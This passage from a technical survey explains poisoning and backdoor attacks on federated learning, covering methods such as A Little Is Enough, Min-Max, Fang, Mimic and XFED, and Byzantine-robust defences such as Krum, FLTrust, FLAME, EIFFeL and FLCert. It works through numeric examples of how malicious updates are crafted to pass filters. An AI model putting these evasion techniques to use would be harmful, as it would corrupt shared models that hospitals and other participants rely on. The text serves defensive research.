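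To install a backdoor, the attacker searches the same range for parameters that produce it and preserve ordinary accuracy. In the first version's experiments, a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell by 50% when 20% of participants were malicious. The conference version, *A little is enough* (2019), reports the same reduction on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with fewer than 25% malicious. These participants could also insert backdoors without hurting accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100.

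The attacker estimates μ and σ from the participants it controls, without knowing the aggregation rule or reading anyone else's update. This works if the data are IID, as Baruch and colleagues assumed. Non-IID data widen the spread of honest updates, which gives the attacker more room to deviate from the mean but also makes its estimates less reliable.

**Inner-product manipulation** exploits the fact that many robust aggregation rules guarantee only that their output will be within some distance of the honest average. If that average is a short vector, another vector can be close to it and still point the opposite way, making their inner product negative. Suppose the honest values of a parameter average +0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. A malicious value of −0.05 is only 0.15 from the average, but if the rule selects it, the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

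The attacker sends the honest average multiplied by −ε. A small ε suits attacks on rules like Krum. Against a plain average with 12 malicious participants out of 50, ε must exceed 38/12, or about 3.2, to reverse the step. The original attack requires knowing the honest participants' updates, which an adversary without access to their devices can only estimate.

In the **Min-Max and Min-Sum** attacks, the attacker looks for the largest deviation from the average honest update that still passes a distance test. The deviation is in a harmful direction, such as opposite to that average. Under Min-Max, the malicious update's greatest distance to any honest update must not exceed the greatest distance between two honest updates. Under Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to all honest updates must not exceed the largest such sum for any honest update.

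Suppose the honest updates are (4, 3) and (4, −3). Their average is (4, 0), and they are 6 apart. Min-Max permits a step of √27, or about 5.2, back from the average to (−1.2, 0). This update moves the first parameter in the opposite direction, yet it is no further from either honest update than they are from each other. Min-Sum permits a step back of only 3, to (1, 0), which slows the parameter's movement but doesn't reverse it.

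Neither attack requires knowing the aggregation rule. The attacker needs the honest participants' updates or, as in the comparisons in *XFED*, uses honestly trained updates from the devices it has compromised as a sample.

**The Fang attack** targets a particular aggregation rule. In the version against Krum, the malicious participants first train honestly and average their models to estimate whether each parameter is about to rise or fall. They then build a model that moves every parameter the opposite way by the same amount, λ, and simulate Krum on this model and their honest ones. They adjust λ until Krum selects the malicious model. If no value works, they add more crafted models to give the first one close neighbours. The attacker must know or guess the rule, and must share data and updates among all the participants it controls. A second version, described by Li and colleagues, targets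 the median and the trimmed mean.

In **the Mimic attack**, every malicious participant copies the same honest participant's update. If 12 of 50 participants copy the update from a children's hospital, that update gets 13/50 of the weight instead of 1/50, and the model fits children better and everyone else worse. Each copy is a genuine update, so no test of a single update can reject it, though FoolsGold would detect that 13 are identical. The attack has no effect if the data are IID. The adversary also has to read the honest update in time to copy it, which is hard from outside. The adversary could get a similar result by training honestly on one unusual dataset and sending the update from many Sybil identities.

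Zhang and colleagues ran all these attacks against 17 defences. The table shows the global model's accuracy, averaged over the defences, for IID and non-IID data and two training algorithms.

| Attack | What the adversary must know | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Gaussian | Nothing about other participants | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Sign-flipping | Its own honest update | 57.9% | 54.2% |
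| A Little Is Enough | Mean and spread of honest updates, estimated from its own participants | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| Inner-product manipulation | Average of the honest updates | 56.4% | 65.5% |
| Fang | The aggregation rule, and its own participants' updates | 60.9% | 50.5% |
| Min-Max | Honest updates, or a sample of them | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| Min-Sum | Honest updates, or a sample of them | 57.3% | 65.7% |
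| Mimic | One honest update | 93.7% | 65.5% |

The crude attacks did at least as well as the subtle ones, partly because the results are averaged over so many defences. A large random update ruins the model under any defence that doesn't catch it, while an update within the spread of honest updates does moderate damage under almost every defence. A Little Is Enough had little effect on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the formula for z_max, which gave values too small for that task, so an attacker would have to tune the shift by hand.

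Attacks that use distances did much more damage with non-IID data. When participants trained for one step per round on MNIST, accuracy under Min-Max was 87.2% with IID data and 27.6% with non-IID data. Honest updates are further apart when the data is non-IID, so the distance test allows a larger deviation.

### Attackers with and without coordination

Most of these attacks work better if the malicious participants pool their updates to estimate how much honest updates vary. *XFED* argues that such coordination is impractical at scale. An adversary controlling 20% of a million phones would have to keep 200,000 devices in contact with a command server. Firewalls might detect that traffic, and losing the server would end the attack. The paper proposes an attack in which the compromised devices never communicate with each other.

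Each malicious device computes an honest update from its own data and adds a vector of length μ that points the opposite way. It cannot see any other update, so it chooses μ using the global models it has received so far. Late in training, the distance between two successive global models is roughly the distance between two honest local models, so the device can use past changes to estimate how much deviation will look normal. For each parameter, it takes the median of the past changes and adds a multiple of their typical deviation from that median. The norm of the resulting vector is μ.

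With 20% malicious participants on MNIST, where accuracy without an attack was about 95%, the loss depended heavily on the defence:

- Federated averaging lost 81 percentage points. FLAME and three other recent filters lost between 79 and 81.
- FoolsGold lost 36 points.
- The median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum lost between 12 and 15.
- FLTrust lost 7, and less than 9 in each of the paper's eight main test settings.

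The simple rules did better than several newer filters here, but on CIFAR-10 the trimmed mean lost 51 points and the median lost 26. FLTrust compares the direction of each update with that of an update the server computes from its own small, clean dataset. *XFED* objects that a server holding client data violates a basic principle of federated learning. However, the data needn't come from the participants if the server can get similar examples elsewhere, which is easier for photographs than for patient records.

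The attack needs no command server, but the adversary must still compromise a fifth of the devices. It also assumes that each device receives the global model in successive rounds, which phones rarely do.

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes an attack in which malicious participants send their updates to an orchestrator, a server the adversary controls, before uploading anything to the real server. The orchestrator has the details of the aggregation rule and any filter. It uses the collected updates as a sample of honest behaviour, simulates the server's check, adds noise so that the poisoned updates pass, and returns them for upload. It can have some participants flip labels and others reverse their updates, and change the mixture every round. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 92.62% to 9.22% even though the server used MUD-HoG, a filter that examines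 each participant's past updates.

Their own defence also uses these histories, but it estimates what each participant's true update should have been and flags those that deviate from it. After identifying the malicious participants, the server reconstructs clean updates for the affected rounds instead of retraining. This brought accuracy back to about 90% with at most a twentieth of the computation needed for retraining. Like FoolsGold, the method needs each participant's past updates, so it suits a group of ten hospitals far better than a network of anonymous phones.

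*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues) describes an attack on filtering in general. Every defence in effect draws a boundary around the updates it trusts. Some defences discard everything outside the boundary, and others gradually reduce its weight. The attacker uses the previous change in the global model as an estimate of the trusted region's centre. It then looks for an update that points in nearly the same direction but is at least a minimum distance from the centre, and flips the signs of some entries. The defence treats each such update as good, and the harm comes from repeating the deviation over many rounds.

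### False sample counts

Federated averaging weights each update by the sample count n_i, which the participant reports itself. If the other participants' counts add up to R, a participant that claims R · a/(1 − a) examples gets a fraction a of the total weight. For example, if ten hospitals have 1,000 records each and report honestly, each gets a tenth of the weight. If one of them instead claims 9,000 records, it gets half the weight, and if it claims 81,000, it gets 90%.

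A false record count reduces the scaling an attacker needs for model replacement. To move the model from w to X, an attacker with share a must multiply X − w by 1/(η·a). With η = 1, the hospital above needs a factor of 10 if it reports its records honestly, but only 2 if it claims 9,000. A false count also weakens a limit on the update's norm. Under a limit of 2, the hospital can move the model by at most 0.2 per round with an honest count and 1.0 with the false one.

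The server can cap the data counts that participants report, check them against outside information such as a hospital's published admissions, or ignore them and weight everyone equally. Equal weights remove the incentive to lie about the counts, but they give a clinic with 50 patients as much influence as a university hospital. Most of the defences that Zhang and colleagues compare assume that participants hold equal amounts of data, so tests of these defences provide little evidence about false counts.

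### Late, missing and empty uploads

A participant can also withhold its update or send it late. The server can't distinguish this from a lost connection, and at least 5% of devices in a cross-device federation drop out even without an attack. If the server waits for everyone, one participant can stall the federation, so a practical system needs a deadline. An adversary who controls enough participants can still make rounds fail. If the server needs 800 uploads from a round of 1,000 and 5% of honest devices drop out, about 160 silent participants are enough. Fewer silent participants do little harm unless they hold data that nobody else has, such as the only records of a rare disease.

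Free-riders take part to get the finished model, or a payment for their help, but skip the training to save computing time or because they have no useful data. Li and colleagues note that dishonest participants may also falsify their costs to claim a higher reward.

A free-rider that uploads zeros slows training. With three such free-riders among ten equally weighted participants, the model moves at 70% of its normal speed, and a free-rider that also inflates its sample count slows it further. Zeros are easy to detect, so a careful free-rider might instead upload the last change in the global model with a little noise added. The server can check for this by comparing each update with that change, although honest updates also resemble it while the model is still improving quickly. Paying participants by how much their updates improve the model on test data would remove much of the incentive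 to free-ride, but the server can do this only if it sees individual updates.

An upload is also a message that the server's software must read, which creates a security risk unrelated to learning. If the software rebuilds whatever program objects a message describes, a malformed message might run code on the server or crash it. The server should therefore accept only plain arrays of numbers with the expected size and type, and its operators should install security updates promptly. The server should also reject entries that aren't finite numbers. A single "not a number" value makes the average for that parameter "not a number" too, and the next round of training would probably spread it through the whole model.

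### What secure aggregation hides

Nearly all of these checks require the server to see each update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. In a common design, every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose participants A, B and C have the updates +0.1, +0.2 and −4 for one parameter. A and B share the number 5, A and C share −2, and B and C share 7. A sends 0.1 + 5 − 2 = 3.1, B sends 0.2 − 5 + 7 = 2.2, and C sends −4 + 2 − 7 = −9. The masks cancel in the sum, which is −3.7, the same as without them. The server learns that something pulled the parameter down sharply, but it can't tell from the individual messages who did it. A real protocol draws its masks from a range so large that a masked value looks random.

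Under secure aggregation, the server can't measure the norm of an individual update, compare updates with one another or remove outliers. It can reject the whole round if the sum looks wrong, but then a single attacker can block every round. If participants multiply their updates by their sample counts before masking them, the server can't cap the counts either. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation makes model replacement easier, and that the server could detect anomalies only if the protocol included a check.

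### Proofs of valid input

In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022), a participant proves that its update satisfies a public condition, such as having a norm of at most 2, without revealing the update. The participants verify one another's proofs.

The method relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing about it until enough of them are combined. To share the number 4, a participant can choose a random line that has the value 4 at x = 0, such as 4 + 3x, and give its values at x = 1, 2 and 3 to three others, who receive 7, 10 and 13. One value doesn't reveal the 4, because a line through that point can have any value at x = 0, but two values determine the line. The three can also add shares of different numbers. If another participant shares the number 1 using the line 1 − 2x, they receive −1, −3 and −5. Their sums are 6, 7 and 8, which lie on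 the line 5 + x and so give the correct total of 5 at x = 0.

If m is the number of malicious participants that the federation wants to withstand, EIFFeL uses curves that only m + 1 shares can determine, so the malicious participants can't reconstruct an update by pooling theirs. A round works as follows:

1. The server publishes the condition.
2. Each participant splits its update and its proof into shares and sends one share of each to every other participant.
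3. The others test the proof on their shares. Any m + 1 of them could do this, so the server has far more results than it needs and can correct false ones.
4. Each participant adds up its shares of the updates that passed and sends the total to the server, which reconstructs the sum of the valid updates.

The correction in step 3 fails if too many results are false or missing. If every malicious participant lies, it works only when fewer than about a third of the participants are malicious. EIFFeL removes an invalid update and keeps the rest, so an attacker can't block the round by sending one. A false proof passes with a probability of at most (2M − 2)/|F|, where M is the number of multiplications in the check and |F| is the size of the number system. The designer can make |F| as large as necessary.

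A norm proof prevents an attacker from replacing the model by scaling up its update, but it doesn't constrain the update's direction. Reversed updates of normal length, updates crafted with the A Little Is Enough attack, and copies of an honest update can all pass. The condition is public, so an attacker can adjust its update until it passes before sending it. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the final sum may include valid updates from malicious participants.

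In one of the Reddit experiments, the server limited the size of every update and added noise. The attackers knew the limit and scaled their updates to fit just under it. Some backdoors still worked well when 50 of the 1,000 participants in each round (5%) were attackers. Limits and noise strong enough to stop them also made the model much worse at its ordinary task.

EIFFeL can enforce stricter conditions than a norm limit. For example, the server could require each update to agree roughly with one it computed on clean public data, which would exclude reversed updates. But the condition must apply to each update separately, and its parameters must be public. Krum and the median don't meet these requirements because they compare updates with one another.

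With 100 participants, 10% of them malicious, EIFFeL trained a digit recogniser to the same accuracy as an unpoisoned federation, taking 2.4 seconds per round. In the basic scheme, each participant sends every other participant a share as long as the update itself, so the amount of data sent rises quickly with the size of the round. For a model with 199,210 parameters, each participant sends almost 20 million numbers in a round of 100, and would send about 1.3 billion in a round of 6,500 phones.

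## Aggregation: how the server's rule limits or passes on a malicious update

Only the server performs aggregation, but a malicious participant can still steer the result if it knows or can guess how the server's rule will handle its update. Extreme values affect the result less under robust aggregation rules than under a weighted mean, but nearly all robust rules require individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

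Much of the theory comes from distributed computing, where researchers call a machine "Byzantine" if it may send anything. The proofs usually assume that malicious participants know the aggregation rule and everyone else's updates, so the guarantees also cover real adversaries, who know less. But the proofs tend to assume that all participants have equal weight and send the gradient of a single training step, which is simpler than federated averaging.

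### Why no weighted average is safe

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one malicious participant can dictate the output of any linear rule, meaning any rule of the form

F = λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_n g_n

with fixed, non-zero weights. Suppose participant n is malicious and wants the output to be U. It sends

g_n = (U − λ_1 g_1 − … − λ_(n−1) g_(n−1)) / λ_n

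The server multiplies this vector by λ_n and adds the other participants' terms, which cancel and leave exactly U. Reducing λ_n doesn't help, because the participant can send a larger vector to compensate. The server would have to set λ_n to zero, which would require knowing who is malicious. Model replacement uses the same formula, except that the attacker usually leaves out the honest terms because it can't see them.

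An example with one parameter is enough to compare the mean with some alternatives. Suppose nine honest participants send the values 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, which average 1.0. A tenth, malicious participant sends either −19 or 0.5.

| Rule | Result if the malicious value is −19 | Result if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.0 | 0.95 |
| Mean after clipping every value to a size of at most 2 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
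| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean after dropping the lowest and highest value | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The value −19 reverses the sign of the mean. Clipping turns it into −2, which limits the error to 0.3, and the last two rules reduce the error to 0.05. But the malicious participant can cause the same error of 0.05 under every rule by sending 0.5, which looks like an ordinary honest value. Trimming removes the 0.5, but it also removes the honest 1.4 at the other end, which shifts the result just as much. A robust rule therefore stops an attacker from gaining anything by sending extreme values, but it can't remove the attacker's influence altogether. The attacks described under upload that stay within the spread of honest values exploit this remaining influence in every parameter at once.

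### Rules that rely on an honest majority

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, drops a share β from each end and averages the rest. If fewer than half of the participants are malicious, the median lies within the range of the honest values. The trimmed mean does too, provided that the server drops at least f values from each end, where f is the number of malicious participants. Since the server doesn't know f, it has to guess, and it may leave malicious extremes in the average or discard more honest values than necessary. For example, dropping four of ten values from each end leaves only the middle two, whose mean is the median.

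Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how accurate these two rules can be when data are IID. Suppose each of n participants has s records and a share α of the participants is malicious. For strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a minimum amount of curvature, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

α/√s + 1/√(ns)

The first term is the effect of the malicious participants and the second is ordinary sampling error. With 100 participants, 10,000 records each and 10% malicious, both terms are 0.001, so the attack roughly doubles a small error. The trimmed mean achieves this rate. The median has an additional error of order 1/s, which doesn't matter if each participant has at least as many records as there are participants.

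These rates assume that the gradient's values for each parameter are not too skewed or prone to extremes. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under a weaker assumption, the error of both rules can grow with the square root of the number of parameters. For the digit recogniser with 199,210 parameters, that is a factor of about 446. Treating parameters separately can also produce an update that suits none of the participants. If three participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of every parameter is 0 and the model doesn't change, although each update would have changed it.

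The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. In the example with three participants, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the mean. Each update pulls this point towards itself with the same strength at any distance, so an attacker gains nothing by moving its update further away in the same direction. As with the ordinary median, more than half of the participants must be honest. The geometric median has no simple formula, so the server approximates it in repeated steps.

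Both kinds of median are biased when honest values are skewed. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which the honest values have a mean of 1.5 but a median of about 1.26. The gap exists even without an attacker, and adding participants doesn't close it.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks one participant's update and discards the rest:

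1. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to these neighbours to get a score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score.

In the ten-number example with f = 1, each value has seven neighbours. The values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score, at 0.44, while −19 scores about 2,772.

Krum compares each update only with its nearest neighbours, which prevents one attack by two colluding participants. Suppose eight honest participants send 1, one malicious participant sends −99, and the server picks the value with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. The second malicious participant can then send about −10.1, which is the mean of all ten values including its own. The mean minimises the total squared distance, so the server picks −10.1. Krum leaves −99 out of the honest values' scores, so each of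 them scores 0 and Krum picks one of them.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum works if 2f + 2 < n, the data are IID and honest gradients are close together. The last condition is strict. With ten participants, one of them malicious, the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one must be less than about 21% of the true gradient's length. Larger training batches reduce this distance, but the true gradient shrinks as the model converges, so the guarantee eventually stops holding. Krum also computes the distance between every pair of updates, or about 21 million distances for a round of 6,500 phones. A common variant, MultiKrum, averages the m updates with the lowest scores, so it discards fewer honest updates.

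Spectral filtering looks for the direction in which the updates differ most, on the assumption that colluding attackers create much of the difference. A direct calculation is too slow for large models because its cost grows with at least the square of the number of parameters. Divide-and-conquer (DnC) uses a random sample of the parameters instead:

1. The server keeps only the sampled parameters and subtracts the average update.
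2. It finds the direction of greatest variation and measures how far each update lies along it, in either direction.
3. It marks the updates that lie furthest out, in a number based on its estimate of f.
4. It repeats this with other samples and averages only the updates that it never marked.

DnC needs an honest majority and a reasonable estimate of f. It can fail when the greatest variation comes from honest participants. If one hospital's unusual patients make its update differ from the rest by more than the attackers' updates do, the server will remove that hospital's update first.

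### Rules that rely on a size limit or on history

Norm bounding is the limit on update length described under local training. The possible damage in one round grows steadily with the number of malicious participants, so there is no threshold at which the method suddenly fails. The limit is hard to choose. In the ten-number example, a limit of 2 gives 0.7. Lowering it to 1 gives 0.7 again, because this also shortens four of the honest values. The best limit, between 1.3 and 1.4, gives 0.76.

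Centred clipping, introduced by Karimireddy and colleagues, measures each update from a reference point v instead of from zero. A natural choice for v is the result of the previous round. The server computes

v + (1/n) Σ (g_i − v) · min(1, τ/|g_i − v|)

so no participant can move the result further than τ/n from v. If v = 0.9 and τ = 0.5 in the ten-number example, the server treats −19 as 0.4 and leaves the honest values alone. The result is 0.94, much closer to 1.0 than ordinary clipping gets.

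The proof covers up to 10% malicious participants, far fewer than the median tolerates in theory, but the rule doesn't discard any participant's update. The server has to choose τ to suit the spread of honest updates, which it doesn't know and which changes during training. If τ is too small, honest updates can move the model only slowly, and if it is too large, malicious updates can move it further. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the rule is compatible with secure aggregation, since the server needs only a sum. But participants would then have to clip their own updates, so a malicious one would have to prove that it had done so.

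Past updates matter because a deviation that can't be detected in one round can still be consistent over many. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any aggregation rule that ignores who sent which update in earlier rounds can leave training with a permanent error, even on IID data. The error is at least proportional to the share of malicious participants and to the variance of honest gradients. This result applies to the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum.

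Their remedy is worker momentum, in which each participant sends a running average of its gradients:

m_i = β · (previous m_i) + (1 − β) · g_i

With a momentum coefficient of β = 0.9, random differences between honest participants shrink to about 23% of their original size, while a steady deviation keeps its full size. An attacker that wants to stay within the range of honest updates can therefore deviate only about a quarter as far. But momentum averages out only the randomness of training batches, so the differences between a children's hospital and a general hospital remain after any number of rounds. Like FoolsGold, the method also needs the same participants to return round after round. If an adversary can use different identities each round, the permanent error applies to every method, including those with memory.

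*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes FLDetector as a method in which the server predicts each participant's model from earlier ones and flags participants whose actual models differ greatly from the prediction over several rounds. This method also requires participants to return in later rounds.

### Rules that rely on clean data

FLTrust compares each participant's update g_i with a reference update g_0 that the server computes from its own clean data. It weights each update by the cosine similarity between g_i and g_0, or by zero if the similarity is negative. Before taking the weighted average, it rescales every update to the length of g_0, so a participant can't gain influence by sending a longer update.

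Suppose the reference is (2, 0) and three participants send (1, 0), (3, 3) and (−10, 0). Their cosine similarities are 1, 0.71 and −1, so the third gets no weight. The server rescales the first two to (2, 0) and (1.41, 1.41), and their weighted average is about (1.76, 0.59).

FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, because attackers can't override the reference by outnumbering honest participants. But the server's data must resemble the participants' data. If the clean dataset contains only adult patients, the update from a children's hospital may point away from the reference and get no weight. A malicious update can still get some weight if it points slightly towards the reference, with its harmful part at right angles to the reference.

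Dou and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that the server has representative data, so their method, SafeFL, generates a substitute:

1. In the opening rounds, the server groups the participants' models into clusters and averages only the largest cluster.
2. It keeps the resulting sequence of global models.
3. It creates artificial examples such that training on them moves a model along roughly the same path.
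4. In later rounds, it measures each participant's loss on these examples and treats unusually high losses as suspicious.

One version accepts only participants whose loss is below the median, so it rejects about half of them in every round, even when nobody is malicious. With two malicious participants among ten, it would exclude at least three honest ones. A second version clusters the losses and can keep more participants. Both versions depend on an honest majority in the early rounds, since otherwise the artificial examples would reproduce a poisoned path.

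### Why non-IID data set a floor on the error

When data are non-IID, a robust rule can harm the model even without an attacker. Suppose 11 honest participants send +1 and ten send −1. The mean is about 0.05, but the median and Krum both give +1, the same result they would give without the ten.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) demonstrated this with 20 honest participants and handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others. The table shows the model's accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy when the server first averaged the updates in random pairs.

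| Rule | IID data | Non-IID data | Non-IID data, updates averaged in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Models trained with Krum or either of the two medians learned to recognize only the two or three most common digits. The accuracy figures therefore understate the problem for anyone who needs the rare digits. In a medical consortium, a similar model would work for common diagnoses but fail for the rare disease that the hospitals wanted to study.

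In bucketing, the server averages updates in random groups before applying its rule. This reduces the variance between honest inputs by a factor equal to the group size and makes the rule less likely to consistently exclude a minority. But one malicious update contaminates its whole group. With one malicious participant among ten, groups of two raise the malicious share of the rule's inputs from 10% to 20%.

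No rule can eliminate the problem, because the server can't always tell an unusual honest participant from a malicious one. Suppose nine participants send 0 and one sends 1, and the server knows that at most one is malicious. There are two possibilities:

- The participant that sent 1 is malicious. All nine honest participants sent 0, so the right answer is 0.
- The participant that sent 1 is honest, and one of the others is malicious. The honest average is then 1/9.

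The server receives identical numbers in both cases, so it has to return the same answer. If it returns 0, it is wrong by 1/9 in the second case. If it returns anything else, it is wrong in the first case, where all the honest participants agree.

Researchers measure this kind of error with a robustness coefficient κ. Let ḡ be the average of the honest updates. A rule F has coefficient κ if, for any updates and any choice of n − f honest participants,

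|F − ḡ|² ≤ κ · (average of |g_i − ḡ|² over the honest participants)

In the second case above, the squared error is 1/81 and the honest variance is 8/81, so κ is at least 1/8. The general lower bound on κ is f/(n − 2f). With ten participants, it is 0.125 for one malicious participant, 0.33 for two, 0.75 for three and 2 for four. If five of the ten are malicious, no rule can give any guarantee.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the coefficient κ for the common rules. Apart from constant factors, the trimmed mean is close to the floor when f is small. Krum and both medians stay at about 1 even when only a tiny share of participants is malicious, because these rules can miss the honest average without any attack. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) contains the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. With one malicious participant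 among ten, its bounds put κ between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum averaging nine updates, and between 0.8 and 6.6 for Krum. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove that MultiKrum is better in this case, but they are consistent with its better record in experiments.

*Fixing by Mixing* also proposes a way to bring the weaker rules close to the floor. Before applying the rule, the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself. In the ten-number example with −19, mixing turns every honest value into exactly 1.0, which raises the median from 0.95 to 1.0. If the malicious value is 0.5, half of the mixed values are 0.9 and half are 1.0, so the median is still 0.95. Mixing removes the bias that the rule introduced but can't remove a plausible malicious value.

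The limit on a single aggregation carries over to training as a whole. In their paper on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues consider honest participants whose gradients vary around their average by at most ζ², measured as a mean squared distance, for every possible model. They proved that for any training method, there are smooth, strongly convex losses for which the final error is at least of the order of

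(f/n) · ζ²/μ

where μ is the minimum curvature. More rounds or larger batches can't reduce this error. It is a worst case, however, and disappears if one model can fit every honest participant's data perfectly. Their gradients then all shrink to zero together, so a malicious update stands out towards the end of training. Very large networks often come close to this. Where the same input deserves different labels for different people, as in next-word prediction, no single model can satisfy everyone, so the escape doesn't apply.

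A fixed limit ζ² on the variation is unrealistic even for simple tasks. Suppose two participants fit y = θx, one with the example x = 1, y = 0 and the other with x = 0, y = 1. Their gradients are θ and 0, so the variance is θ²/4, which has no upper limit. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the variance grow with the average gradient:

variance of honest gradients ≤ G² + B² · |average honest gradient|²

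G measures the disagreement that remains even at the best model, and B measures how much the disagreement grows away from it. For smooth, strongly convex losses with G > 0, they proved that a guarantee is possible only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and that the excess loss in the worst case is then at least

(1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

With B = 0, this requires that fewer than half of the participants are malicious. With B² = 2, the limit falls to a quarter, so an honest majority is necessary but may be far from sufficient. In a consortium of ten hospitals, two of them malicious, increasing B² from 0 to 2 triples the minimum error. With three malicious hospitals and B² = 2, no guarantee is possible.

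An experiment by Allouah and colleagues fits this result. Ten honest participants each had images of only one digit, and one to nine malicious participants sent reversed gradients. The server combined mixing with the trimmed mean, Krum, the median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the participants were malicious. The model was a simple logistic regression, so the experiment tests the theory under favourable conditions and doesn't show that the limit for deep networks is also a quarter.

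### Clustering and detection

Clustering rules try to sort participants into honest and malicious groups, instead of limiting everyone's influence. The simplest rules divide the updates into two clusters and keep the larger one. They discard some updates even in a round without an attack, and if malicious participants outnumber honest ones, the server keeps the wrong cluster.

FLAME avoids the forced division by using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds any number of dense groups and labels isolated points as outliers. The server compares the directions of the updates and accepts only a cluster that contains more than half of them. It then shortens long updates to the median length and adds random noise to the average to weaken any remaining backdoor. FLAME needs an honest majority whose updates form a single dense group. Honest updates may be scattered when the data is non-IID, and malicious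 updates designed together may be close to one another.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by assuming that the server knows at least two participants to be honest. The server reduces the updates to two dimensions with principal component analysis, as in the label-flipping defence described under local training. It then uses the distance between two trusted participants' updates to decide how close updates must be to count as neighbours. The server can recognise the honest cluster by its trusted members instead of by its size. A generative model creates artificial points around the edge of this cluster, and the server clusters everything again. These points can connect the cluster to honest participants that the first clustering left out. The server removes the artificial points before averaging.

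This allows the number of active attackers to change from round to round. But the trusted participants must be representative. If they were two similar city hospitals, the distance between their updates would be small, and by that standard a rural hospital's update would look isolated. The artificial points could presumably also connect the honest cluster to a malicious update just outside it. EnCAgg's threat model assumes that attackers don't know the aggregation rule, so it doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately places an update there.

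The server can also judge participants by how much they contribute to accuracy. *FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) uses the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. A participant's Shapley value is the average change in accuracy when that participant joins a group, over all the orders in which participants could join.

Suppose an untrained model is 10% accurate. Two honest participants, A and B, each raise its accuracy to 60% alone and to 80% together. A malicious participant, C, leaves accuracy at 10% alone, lowers it to 40% when added to A or B, and lowers it to 70% when added to both. C's effect is therefore 0 if it joins first, −20 points if it joins second and −10 points if it joins third. Its Shapley value is the average of these effects, −10 points, while A and B each have +35.

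FedSV can give an unusual hospital a good score if its data help the others, which is an advantage over comparing updates directly. However, it requires considerable computation. Twenty participants can form more than a million groups, so FedSV estimates the scores from a sample of joining orders and averages them over rounds. It then divides the participants into two clusters only if this explains enough of the variation in their scores, and otherwise keeps everyone. The server needs labelled test data to measure accuracy, and a backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary accuracy won't lower a participant's score. Otmani and colleagues tested FedSV on handwritten digits with 20 participants, 4 to 10 of them malicious, a setting closer to a consortium than to a federation of phones.

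### Certified defences

Most defences have been shown to resist only particular attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a given prediction. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) includes two such methods, CRFL and FLCert, in its review.

FLCert trains several global models on separate groups of participants and lets the models vote on each input. If the groups don't overlap, a malicious participant can affect only one model and so change at most one vote. If the winning label has V_1 votes and the runner-up has V_2, the prediction is safe from f malicious participants whenever

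V_1 − V_2 > 2f

because each of them can at most take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up.

Suppose 1,000 participants form 100 groups of ten, and for one image 80 models vote "dog" and 15 vote "cat". Up to 32 malicious participants cannot change the answer, whatever they send, because even if they switched 32 votes from "dog" to "cat", "dog" would still win by 48 to 47. This guarantee applies to each input separately, and an image on which the models are almost evenly divided may have no protection.

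Even a unanimous vote of 100 models can withstand at most 49 malicious participants, or 4.9% of this federation's 1,000. More groups would raise that number, but each model would then learn from fewer participants and probably make more mistakes. Ten hospitals could form five groups of two, which would tolerate at most two malicious hospitals. Each Sybil identity counts as a separate malicious participant, so the certificate is useful only if the federation can limit how many an adversary registers. But FLCert doesn't have to inspect individual updates. If each group uses plain averaging, the server needs only the group's sum, which secure aggregation can provide.

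CRFL certifies predictions against backdoors with a single global model. In each round, the server limits the length of the model's parameter vector and adds random noise to it. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote of their predictions. A backdoor that shifts the parameters only slightly is hard to distinguish from the noise, so it can't change a clear majority.

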